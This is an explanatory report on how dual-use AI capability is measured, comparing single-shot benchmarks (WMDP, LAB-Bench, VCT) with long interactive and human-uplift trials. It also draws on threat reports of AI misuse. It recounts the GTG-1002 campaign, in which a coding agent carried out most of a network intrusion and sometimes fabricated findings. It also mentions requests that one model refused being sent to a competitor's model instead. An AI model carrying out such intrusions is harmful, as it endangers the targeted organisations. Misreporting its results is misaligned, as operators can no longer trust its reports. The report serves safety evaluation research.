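# Sustained interactive evaluation and single-shot benchmarks as measures of dual-use AI capability

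## What separates a single-shot benchmark from a sustained interactive evaluation?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer hard questions in biology, chemistry and computer security. Some of this skill is called dual-use capability because it serves legitimate work and could also serve serious harm. A model that can work out why a virus culture keeps dying is useful to a vaccine laboratory, but it could also help someone who wants the virus for an attack. Finding flaws in software is routine work for security engineers and also the first step in a break-in.

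Developers measure dual-use capability because their own rules require it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have each published a safety framework that sets in advance which capabilities would make a model too risky without extra safeguards. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum on its members' practices, gives a typical threshold: the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Governments want the same information for regulation and national security, and the UK's AI Security Institute runs its own tests.

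That threshold concerns what people could do with a model's help, but most of the tests measure what a model does without people. In a single-shot benchmark, a tester asks a model each question in a fixed set once and scores the answer. In a sustained interactive evaluation, a person or a software agent works on a task with a model for hours or longer, and can check and revise along the way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated tests are fast but often give an incomplete view, while studies with people take much longer but produce evidence that applies better to real risk.

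### One problem, tested twice

Take a problem with no danger in it. A bakery has moved to a new building, and its sourdough loaves now come out flat.

A benchmark would present this problem as a short paragraph. The recipe, flour and oven are the same as before, but the old kitchen was at 24 °C and the new one is at 17 °C, and the dough still rises for four hours. Five statements follow, labelled A to E, and the model must pick every true one. A program sends the text with an instruction to reply in letters only. The model replies "A, D", which matches the answer key, so the program records a 1. Answering only "A" would have scored 0. The program then opens a fresh session and sends the next question. The benchmark score is the share of 1s. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used a similar format for most of its standalone models,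 which worked without human participants. Each question had four to ten statements, and the model had to identify all the correct ones.

Whoever wrote the bakery question had already done most of the diagnosis by noticing the temperature, putting it in the text, leaving out everything irrelevant and including the right explanation among the options.

In a sustained interactive evaluation, a volunteer who has never baked gets the same problem. She has the baker's email ("loaves flat since the move, please help"), two months of kitchen logs, some photographs, a web browser, and a chat window with a model in it. Her time budget, the longest she may spend on the task, is three hours, and she has to hand in a diagnosis and a new baking schedule. She pastes in the email, and the model suggests a weak starter. Forty minutes later she finds in the logs that the starter has been rising normally, and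 she tells the model. The next reply is a question about room temperature. She finds that column in the logs and gets advice to let the dough rise longer, but she notices that the longer rise would run past opening time, so she asks again. Every half hour she records her best answer so far, which is called a checkpoint. A grader who does not know whether she had a model scores all the checkpoints.

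The model's first guess was wrong, which would have scored zero on the benchmark, but the volunteer lost only forty minutes. A model can just as easily get the benchmark item right but fail to help a volunteer who never thinks to mention the temperature. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that in biology, single-shot testing could underestimate or overestimate what people achieve with a model.

Interactive tests can be very long, whether they are in silico (done on a computer) or wet-lab (done by hand with biological material). Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for their most involved in silico tasks, and the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

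### Retries, conversations, agents and people

Several different arrangements give a model more than one chance, and it is easy to run them together.

In the simplest case, independent tries, the tester asks the same question again in a fresh session, and nothing carries over. Suppose a model answers the bakery question correctly 20% of the time. Over ten independent tries, the chance of at least one right answer is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This figure can overstate the model's capability, because somebody still has to recognise which of the ten answers is right. The calculation also assumes that 20% is the chance on this particular question. A model that averages 20% across a benchmark may always get one question in five right and never the other four, in which case ten tries add nothing. Researchers also repeat questions to estimate the success rate more precisely. Chang, Anderson and Hofman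 (2025), in *ChatBench*, collected 50 answers per model and question for this purpose.

In a multi-turn conversation, each message builds on the ones before, so a mistake can be corrected or can become an assumption that undermines everything after it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) cites evidence of such effects when it warns that single-turn tests may not reliably predict how a model behaves over a whole conversation. Some multi-turn tests replace the human with a simulated user, a second model that plays the human's part. A multi-turn test isn't necessarily a sustained one, since a two-minute conversation of four messages also counts as multi-turn.

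An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next step. Given the bakery's files, an agent could search the logs itself, plot temperature against loaf height and test its own hypothesis. Instead of the volunteer's three hours, it gets a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write on the task. Tokens are chunks of text, often shorter than a word. The agent's score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or repeated tries. A low score after little elicitation is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

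A person working with a model is a different system again. She can bring in facts the model lacks, compare two models against each other, or ignore good advice. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) shows why an agent's solo run cannot stand in for this. Its authors had five people redo the computations behind 20 published papers, some by hand and some with an agent, and found that the agent's help showed up in completion time and in recovery from blockers. An agent's solo pass rate would have contained neither. (The five were also co-authors and knew when they had the agent, and the study could not check whether the reproductions were correct, so the result is about process.)

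### Person alone, model alone, both together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that every study measure three success rates on the same tasks: people without AI (H), the model without people (AI), and people with the model (HAI).

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than the same kind of person achieves without it. A single-shot benchmark measures the model's performance alone, which is not part of that comparison.

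A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people by giving it to one group (the treatment group) and withholding it from another (the control group), usually at random. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift as the increase over what other public tools allow, and its control group had ordinary web search. That is the right comparison for a risk question, since anyone planning harm already has the web. Such a control group is getting harder to arrange. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had to keep theirs from seeing the AI summaries that now appear above Google's results.

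Researchers also have to choose who counts as "the same kind of person". Most of these studies recruit novices, meaning people without training in the field, but they define novices differently, so a gain in one study's group may not hold for another's. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in microbiology, cell biology or a related science, and excluded anyone who had finished a degree in the life sciences. Zhang and colleagues recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, including philosophers and programmers.

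*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the term "uplift" because it presupposes improvement, and prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, zero or negative. The objection is fair, but "uplift" is too well established in the dual-use literature to drop, so the term has to allow for a result of zero or less.

A harmless medical study shows how far apart the three rates can be. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK invented medical scenarios and asked which conditions might explain the symptoms. On their own, three models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the control group. The transcripts show two problems. In conversation, the models mentioned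 a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, partly because users left out symptoms. Many users then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. The study is useful because it shows that such a gap can occur, but the gap's size is weak evidence about current models, since those tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) date from 2024 and are much less capable.

Chang and colleagues found something similar with school and college questions. They gave 396 multiple-choice questions to models alone, to people alone and to people chatting with a model. Two models differed by an average of 25 percentage points when tested alone. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used them, or to 5 when people had tried the question themselves first. A formula combining the person-alone and model-alone scores predicted the joint score only moderately well (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.63,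 where 1 is perfect). The participants were online workers offered a small bonus, and they did not put in anything close to hours of determined effort. More time might close the gap or widen it.

Benchmarks are still useful because they are cheap and repeatable, and a model that scores consistently below one already judged safe probably does not need a months-long trial. But a model's benchmark score does not determine its uplift, which is how much it improves people's success rate. Suppose people succeed 10% of the time alone and 30% with a model. The uplift is 20 percentage points whether the model alone scores 60% or 20%. If it scores 60%, its users succeed only half as often as the model does alone. If it scores 20%, people with the model do better than either does alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. They measure synergy by dividing the success rate of people with the model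 (HAI) by the higher of the rates for people alone (H) and the model alone (AI), which gives 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

Stay with those invented figures: 10 of 100 people succeed without a model, and 30 of 100 with one.

The difference is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points, and the ratio is 30 ÷ 10 = 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the control group's odds are 10/90, or about 0.11, and the treatment group's are 30/70, or about 0.43. The odds ratio is the treatment group's odds divided by the control group's, which is about 3.9.

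All three are correct, but each can mislead. A difference doesn't show the starting point. Rises from 10% to 30% and from 70% to 90% are both 20 points, but the first triples the number of people who succeed, while the second is on a task most people could already do. When success is very rare, the difference looks negligible even if the number of successes doubles.

A ratio doesn't show how large the rates being compared are. *What's the Risk*, a guide for medical readers, points out that 0.2% against 0.1% and 90% against 45% both give a ratio of 2. Ratios also have a ceiling that depends on the control group. Vaccaro and colleagues, who make the ratio their main measure, offer a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. If more than 20% of the control group succeed, no model can produce a fivefold gain, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.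 If no one in the control group succeeds, any success in the treatment group makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability, which makes sense if the control group's zero is reliable. But on a task so hard that nearly everyone fails in every group (a floor effect), a single lucky success in the treatment group would raise the same flag.

The odds ratio causes confusion mostly because readers mistake it for a ratio of probabilities. In the invented example, the odds ratio is 3.9, but people with the model are only 3 times as likely to succeed. According to *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, the two ratios are close when the outcome is rare, below about 10%, and differ more as it becomes common.

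| Control group | Treatment group | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 | 3.9 |
| 45% | 90% | 45 points | 2 | 11 |
| 70% | 85% | 15 points | 1.2 | 2.4 |

In AI trials, an odds ratio can be much larger than the ratio of the success rates. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model reached the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% without. The paper's headline figure is an adjusted odds ratio of 7.0, but the ratio of the two percentages is about 2.4. Researchers still use odds ratios because logistic regression, the standard method for analysing yes-or-no outcomes, produces them directly. The solution is to report the raw percentages as well. CONSORT (2025), the reporting checklist for randomised trials, includes both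 an absolute and a relative measure among the items to report for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Performance as a curve over time

The 10% and the 30% also depend on when somebody stopped the clock. Suppose the bakery study had run to ten hours, with checkpoints on the way. These figures are invented too:

| Time spent | Without a model | With a model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | 16% | 14 points | 8 |
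| 1 hour | 4% | 24% | 20 points | 6 |
| 3 hours | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| 10 hours | 26% | 32% | 6 points | 1.2 |

In this example, the uplift ratio for one model in one study ranges from 8 down to 1.2, depending on when it is measured. The model mainly saves time, and people without it nearly catch up by the end. Whether that is reassuring depends on how patient the person of concern is. The gap could just as easily widen if people without a model reach a problem they can't solve by searching the web. A study that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish the two patterns. Zhang and colleagues therefore collected each participant's best guess at regular intervals, along with a confidence rating and running notes, to see at what stage models help most, when the help levels off, and whether it ever starts to do harm.

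The timing of access to the model also matters. Gupta and colleagues had some participants plan with a model from the start, while others planned without one on the first day and revised their plans with one on the second. They report the two gains separately, as generative and revisionist uplift, because a model may not help equally with writing a plan and revising one.

A single-shot score is one point on a third curve, separate from the two human curves. This curve is for the standalone model and has tokens instead of hours on the horizontal axis. The point is usually near the left end, but it is farther right for models that write out long reasoning before they reply. To measure the rest of the curve, a tester has to give the model a larger token budget and let it act as an agent. Measuring the human curves requires human participants and hours of their time.

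## How do people who misuse AI models actually work with them?

Paying people to spend hours with a model makes sense as a safety test only if people who misuse models also spend hours with them. A benchmark question better represents misuse by someone who needs a single fact. The main public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned for misuse. These reports describe a lot of long, iterative work, especially in computer intrusion, but also some misuse with very little back-and-forth.

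### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful.

People chose the targets. Claude then worked through each stage largely by itself, wrote up its findings and waited at certain points for a person to approve the next step. In one of two examples Anthropic gives, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting stolen data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The group's software kept records between sessions, so a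 campaign could run over several days without anyone having to work out where it had stopped.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace, volume and pattern of activity. This measure favours a system that could carry out several operations per second, and gives little weight to a person who spends five minutes deciding which organisation to attack. The operators also had to check Claude's work, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have obtained login credentials that did not work.

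### How long other campaigns lasted

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyber cases, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack instead of just answering questions about it. The table shows some working patterns, including two from biology.

| Who | Reported length of use | Who did what |
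|---|---|---|
| Lone activist attacking European political organisations | A month | One person managed agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and vetted findings |
| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | About three weeks on one stolen access key, with some break-ins taking only hours | Operators set general goals, and agents kept going until they met them |
| Chinese-speaking espionage group, including two undergraduates | At least a month | Agents looked for software flaws around the clock, and people stepped in for some intrusions |
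| Bird-flu researcher | Several weeks and thousands of messages | The researcher got help with planning, data analysis and writing |
| Applicant for a virus research grant | About an hour | Claude drafted the whole application |

Anthropic says that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. An evaluation that tests only agents working alone would not measure what a model can do with a human directing it.

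Some of the clearest examples of iteration come from weapons engineering. A team in northern Yemen used several copies of Claude to develop guidance software, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The team test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working device. In another case, a researcher in China developed 12 versions of a suite of military targeting software.

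The people in the weapons cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, so the cases provide little evidence about novices, who are the focus of many safety thresholds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes the closest cyber example, a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

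Anthropic warns that its 2026 case studies "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, from first scouting to final damage.

Most accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Sixty-nine percent used it to develop tools, mostly malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between systems inside a network. GTG-1002, where the AI worked at nearly every stage, was therefore unusual. Those 54 accounts averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk scale, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. The scale combines automated classifiers with investigators' judgements, and Claude itself grades each account's technical sophistication.

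The use of AI models inside compromised networks seems to be growing. Between the first and second halves of the year, requests for tool development fell by 12%, while requests to find user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

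It's harder to tell from this sample how iterative the work was. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques, and 80% of accounts used Claude Code, which suggests that few of them stopped after one question. But the researchers included only accounts with enough detail to map onto the catalogue, and an account with one harmful question would rarely have qualified. A count of techniques also doesn't measure time, since someone could ask about 16 in an afternoon. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts with medium risk scores, but its software linked them into one continuous operation, which set it apart.

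### High volume without iteration

A large number of requests can also come from repeating one short exchange. Anthropic describes a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites and published at least 8,913 articles in roughly 20 languages. Its prompts specified a fixed format and exact lengths, so that software could generate and publish the articles automatically. A test that scores one answer at a time is a reasonable match for the writing part of that operation.

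OpenAI's latest report, from October 2026, describes two influence operations that fall somewhere between single-shot and sustained use. *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, reports that an Iranian operation used ChatGPT to polish articles and then to draft emails offering them to editors. Nearly 100 articles appeared under seven invented bylines between July 2025 and October 2026. Although the campaign lasted more than a year, any one article may have needed only a few exchanges.

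The Russian operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America, and people did much of the work that made it convincing. Local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, interviewed experts and wrote reports. *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, an article in the Italian newspaper Il Tempo, quotes OpenAI as saying that the operation used AI mainly to write internal reports.

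### Several models in one operation

A single company's logs may also miss part of a user's work. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted a growing number of users who appeared to combine several models. For instance, a likely Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February 2026, describes people who used different models at different points in their work.

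Anthropic also found people combining several models. The operators of a network of deceptive dating apps used Claude to chat as fake people, a smaller model to suggest replies for paid workers, and an image model to make profile pictures. A platform serving dozens of life scientists sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Testing one model at a time can underestimate what someone with access to several could do.

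### Biology and the tacit-knowledge argument

Few cases of possible misuse in biology are public. Anthropic presents five, and says that to its knowledge no company had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. All five involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. One of them, a bird-flu researcher, used only models from the company's weakest class, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. These cases show how professionals use AI for research with possible military value, but not how a novice would try to make a weapon.

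The argument that a novice would need prolonged help rests mostly on history. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley drew on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists to explain why biological weapons programmes so often disappointed the governments and groups that paid for them. Living organisms are sensitive to handling, and written instructions cannot cover everything that goes wrong. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, like a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready, which people learn through practice and from experienced colleagues. Secrecy made the problem worse by keeping apart people who needed to learn from one another.

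If troubleshooting is the main obstacle, one good answer at the start is unlikely to get a novice past it. The novice would have to try something, notice what went wrong, describe it to the model and try again. That is a good reason to include repeated attempts in an evaluation.

Earlier programmes had no AI models, so their failures can't show whether a model would succeed as the troubleshooter or how useful it would be. Laboratory trials test this directly. The history doesn't rule out substantial help. Experts can put some of their tacit knowledge into words when a learner asks the right question, and a model may have learned from many such explanations. It might also partly replace the colleagues whom a secret programme can't consult. But a novice may not know which details to report, and a model can't give someone manual skill or solve the management problems that also held programmes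 back.

### Which misuse companies notice

Long campaigns leave more evidence, so they may be overrepresented in threat reports. Suppose 900 people each ask a model one harmful question and 100 people run long campaigns. If the AI company catches 1% of the first group and 50% of the second, it will find 9 one-question users and 50 campaigns. Campaigns would make up 85% of detected cases but 10% of all cases. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true detection rates.

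Some evidence suggests that misuse is easier to detect across a series of requests than in a single one. According to Anthropic, the sustained nature of the GTG-1002 attack eventually exposed it. In a Russian case involving military supplies, Anthropic found the activity hard to identify because each request looked mundane on its own.

The bias could also go in the opposite direction. A filter may catch a single blatant request immediately but miss a careful group that spreads its work across accounts and companies. People can also run models on their own computers, where no AI company sees the conversation. The targeting-software researcher in China, for example, used a self-hosted model alongside Claude.

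Self-reporting is a separate problem because AI companies choose which cases to publish, and outsiders generally can't inspect the conversations. Publishing a dramatic case can also make a company's model look powerful and the company look vigilant. Outside evidence sometimes confirms that an attack took place, but reveals less about how the attackers used AI. For instance, Microsoft independently described a method of attack through hotel Wi-Fi that also appears in Anthropic's 2026 report, but this doesn't verify Anthropic's account of how the attackers and Claude divided the work.

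People who misuse models may exaggerate their achievements, so even full access to their conversations would leave some doubt. CNA reports that operators of the Russian think tank asked OpenAI's models to find incidents they could take credit for, even ones in which they had played no part.

These problems make it impossible to estimate from threat reports what share of misuse is iterative. They matter much less for showing that serious iterative misuse happens, which takes only a few reliable cases. For an evaluation of catastrophic risk, whether such misuse happens is more important than how common it is, because a safety team has to consider the rare person who will spend weeks on an attack, even if most people who misuse the model give up after one answer.

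### Where long evaluations match real misuse

Sustained interactive evaluation most closely matches actual misuse in computer intrusion and software development by people who can direct agents and check their results. In several documented cases, people worked for days or weeks and tried again after failures. Controlled cyber trials can measure how much the extra time helps.

The evidence is weaker for novices in cyber. Some people with limited skills have produced harmful software with AI, but Anthropic's sample of banned accounts doesn't show how long such people typically persist or how often they fail. Evaluators should therefore record results early as well as late, rather than assume that every novice will use the full time budget.

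Both short and long sessions are realistic for trained biologists who use AI for research planning and writing. One scientist worked with Claude for weeks, and another obtained a complete grant application in an hour. There is no comparable public case of a novice using AI over a long period to make a biological weapon. The reasons for running long biology trials with novices are the historical importance of troubleshooting and the severe consequences if a determined novice succeeded.

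Single-answer tests still suit mass-produced articles, routine scam messages and other work where the first usable reply is enough. They may also suit an expert who lacks just one piece of information, since a single reply could matter a great deal to someone who can do the rest without the model.

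## What does a single scored answer leave out?

Single-shot benchmarks are the cheapest way to compare models. Anyone can compare this year's model with last year's on identical questions.

The time savings are large. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) covers 192 models and 5,255 questions, or about a million answers if every model answered every question. People are much slower. Zhang and colleagues gave each of 60 virology questions to two participants, who had up to 90 minutes per question, so the benchmark could take up to 180 hours of participants' time.

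### How three well-known benchmarks work

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) tests knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. Li, Pan and colleagues (*The WMDP Benchmark*, 2024) wanted a public test that wouldn't help anyone build a weapon, so they left out the most sensitive material and asked about related knowledge, such as a neighbouring topic or one component of a larger task. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop. One version has 4,157 questions, each with four options.

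A language model scores every possible next token before it produces any text. The WMDP test takes whichever of A, B, C and D scores highest as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write a reply. Random guessing would get 25%. Yi-34B, one of the stronger open models of its size at the time, got 76.3% on biology and 45.8% on cybersecurity.

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but that a high score doesn't show that a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a sequence of steps. They also tested two models on 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to publish. Both did about as well on these as on the public questions, which suggests that the public set is a reasonable proxy for more hazardous knowledge, though it doesn't test whether a model can apply that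 knowledge.

WMDP is also used to test unlearning, the removal of hazardous knowledge from a model. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses it this way on two small models, counting a lower score as success. The research institute Ai2 found that WMDP scores depend more on general reasoning than on safety, so a lower score may just mean a weaker model.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, also dates from 2024. Its multiple-choice questions cover skills a biology research assistant would need, including recalling papers, reading figures, searching databases, working with DNA sequences and finding faults in laboratory protocols. The score is the share of questions the model answers correctly. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists only certain sections of LAB-Bench among the tests AI companies use, so it's worth checking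 which sections a company's score covers.

The 2025 Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is closer to practical work. Test-takers have to work out what has gone wrong in a virology experiment or how to fix it, and the test's writers tried to choose questions that a web search wouldn't answer. The format is all-or-nothing, as in the bakery question. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, according to Epoch AI. Zhang and colleagues report that the leading model at the time beat 94% of the experts.

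The experts' score looks low partly because of this format. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get all six statements in a question right only 26% of the time (0.8⁶). Random guessing would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and 0.1% of ten-statement ones. A score of 40% on VCT is therefore much better than 40% on WMDP.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only the 107 of VCT's 279 questions that don't need images, and describes VCT as a measure of virology knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. Some other biology tests ask for a written answer, which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, grades against a rubric. These tests remove the list of options, but the model still gets no feedback on whether its answer works.

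### Which questions still tell models apart?

A benchmark is saturated when the models of interest all score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. Some questions become saturated long before others, so researchers also look at individual questions, or items.

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates an ability for each model and two properties for each item. Difficulty is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering correctly. Discrimination is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

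P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination.

Suppose two models have abilities of 3 and 4, and each item's discrimination, a, is 2. On an easy item with a difficulty of 0, their chances of success are 99.8% and 99.97%, so the result barely helps to show which model is better. On an item with a difficulty of 3.5, the chances are 27% and 73%. A few well-chosen items can therefore replace many others. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports that about ten items, chosen to suit each model, were enough to estimate its score on several safety benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost.

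RAND, an American research organisation, applied the method to dual-use biology in August 2026. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent progress was concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers expect to be relevant to real-world risk.

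An overall score can hide progress on hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, of which every current model gets 80 right and the other 20 are hard. If an older model answers 5 of the hard questions correctly and a newer one answers 15, the newer model can do three times as many of the hard tasks, but the overall score rises only from 85% to 95%.

If every model can answer a question about a dangerous skill, the question no longer helps rank them, but it can still matter for safety because the skill is now available to anyone who uses one of the models. The RAND result also concerns differences between models, and its link to real-world risk is a theory about the tasks. Testing that theory would require people to attempt realistic work with the models.

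### Why a single answer can underestimate a model

A single-shot benchmark doesn't test whether a model can fix its mistakes, which is what matters when a mistake sets the user back only a little. For example, a programmer who runs faulty code usually gets an error message within seconds and can paste it back into the chat for the model to correct.

People can also split a problem into parts. A model asked for a complete plan to move a bakery may forget the permits or put the oven in an impossible place. If the owner asks about the permits, the floor plan and the staff rota separately, she can check each answer before using it in the next question.

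The user also learns as she goes. By the third hour she knows the right terms and which details the model needs, so she asks better questions than she did at the start. A benchmark doesn't measure the effect of this improvement because its wording stays the same throughout.

Zhang and colleagues add that people can check one model against another. Suppose two models are each wrong 20% of the time, independently. Both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right at least 94% of the time (64/68). Real models probably share more mistakes than this, because they learn from much of the same text. Disagreement helps only someone who can work out which model is right. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about half the participants who had models expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

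Finally, a refusal may score zero on a benchmark even if a persistent user would eventually have got some help.

### Ten steps, with and without feedback

Some arithmetic shows how much error correction could matter. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which have to be right, and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. With one try at each step, it completes the whole task 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%.

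If each step allows up to three tries and the user notices every error, a step fails only when all three tries fail, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. The chance of finishing all ten steps is then 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%.

If the user notices only half the errors, the other half go into the next step and ruin the result. Each try succeeds 80% of the time and produces an error the user notices 10% of the time. The user retries after a noticed error, up to three tries in total. Each step now succeeds with probability 0.8 + (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.888. The chance that all ten steps succeed is 0.888¹⁰, or about 30%.

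| Share of errors noticed | One try per step | Up to two tries | Up to three tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Half | 11% | 28% | 30% | 31% |
| 90% | 11% | 56% | 74% | 78% |
| All | 11% | 66% | 92% | 100% |

Extra time helps little without feedback. A user who notices half the errors gains almost nothing from unlimited tries, because the errors she misses are the ones that stop her. If she notices 90% of them instead, her chance of success in three tries rises from 30% to 74%.

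These figures assume that every try is independent, so a failure doesn't change the chance of success on the next try or the next step. In fact, if the model can never do a step, extra tries won't help, as with repeated tries at a benchmark question. The figures also assume that the user never rejects a correct step and that a missed error can't be repaired later. In practice, an error missed at step three may become obvious at step six, though fixing it then means redoing the work in between.

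The value of a long session depends on the field. Software often shows quickly whether a step worked, but a failed cell culture may not be apparent for days, and several mistakes could have caused it.

This model would score 80% on a benchmark that tested these steps one at a time. That is far above the 11% for the whole task in one pass, but below the 92% that a user with perfect feedback could reach.

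### Why a single answer can overestimate a model

Whoever writes a benchmark question has already picked out the relevant facts and often put the right answer among the options.

These advantages compound. Suppose a model answers correctly 70% of the time when it has all the relevant facts. Suppose also that a novice includes those facts in 60% of her questions, and recognises and uses a correct answer 80% of the time. If she fails otherwise, and these chances are independent, she succeeds 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 34%, of the time. The benchmark score would still be 70%. In the British medical-advice trial, people similarly left out symptoms and ignored correct suggestions.

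The hardest part for a novice is often judging whether the model's answer is right. Benchmark graders have an answer key, but she has only her own knowledge and whatever she can check. If a model is right 70% of the time and sounds just as sure when it is wrong, she could spend hours working from a wrong answer.

### What happens when a task arrives in pieces

Users rarely put everything into their first message, and models often do worse when the details come later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one example, Jay needs 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first message asks only how long it will be before he's ready, and later messages add the other facts. If the melting comes last, a model that answers before then will say three hours. The right answer is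 five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries. A small model simulated the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. Average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% in conversation, and it dropped even in two-turn conversations. Models tended to guess at missing details, give a finished answer too soon and then rely on that answer after new facts had contradicted it.

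Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi repeated each conversation and found that the best runs were only slightly worse than with a full instruction, but the gap between the best and worst runs grew a lot. This matters for misuse because a patient user can start again several times and keep the best result, if she can recognise it.

The researchers think that real conversations would go worse than their simulations, in which the user always supplies every fact eventually. But their simulated user only passed on pieces of the instruction. A real person might object to a wrong answer, or copy all the facts into a new chat.

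Researchers also disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model misunderstands what the user wants, and that its underlying capability is intact. Their method for reducing the misunderstanding recovered a significant part of the lost performance across several models. If they are right, people who learn to explain themselves clearly should see a smaller drop.

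### Do newer models still lose accuracy?

*TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request alone, and GPT-4.1 judged which was better. If conversation made no difference, the in-conversation reply would win about 50% of the time. It won 47.6% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat. Every request made sense without the earlier messages, so missing facts can't explain the gap. The win rates reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, though, and a less preferred reply isn't necessarily wrong.

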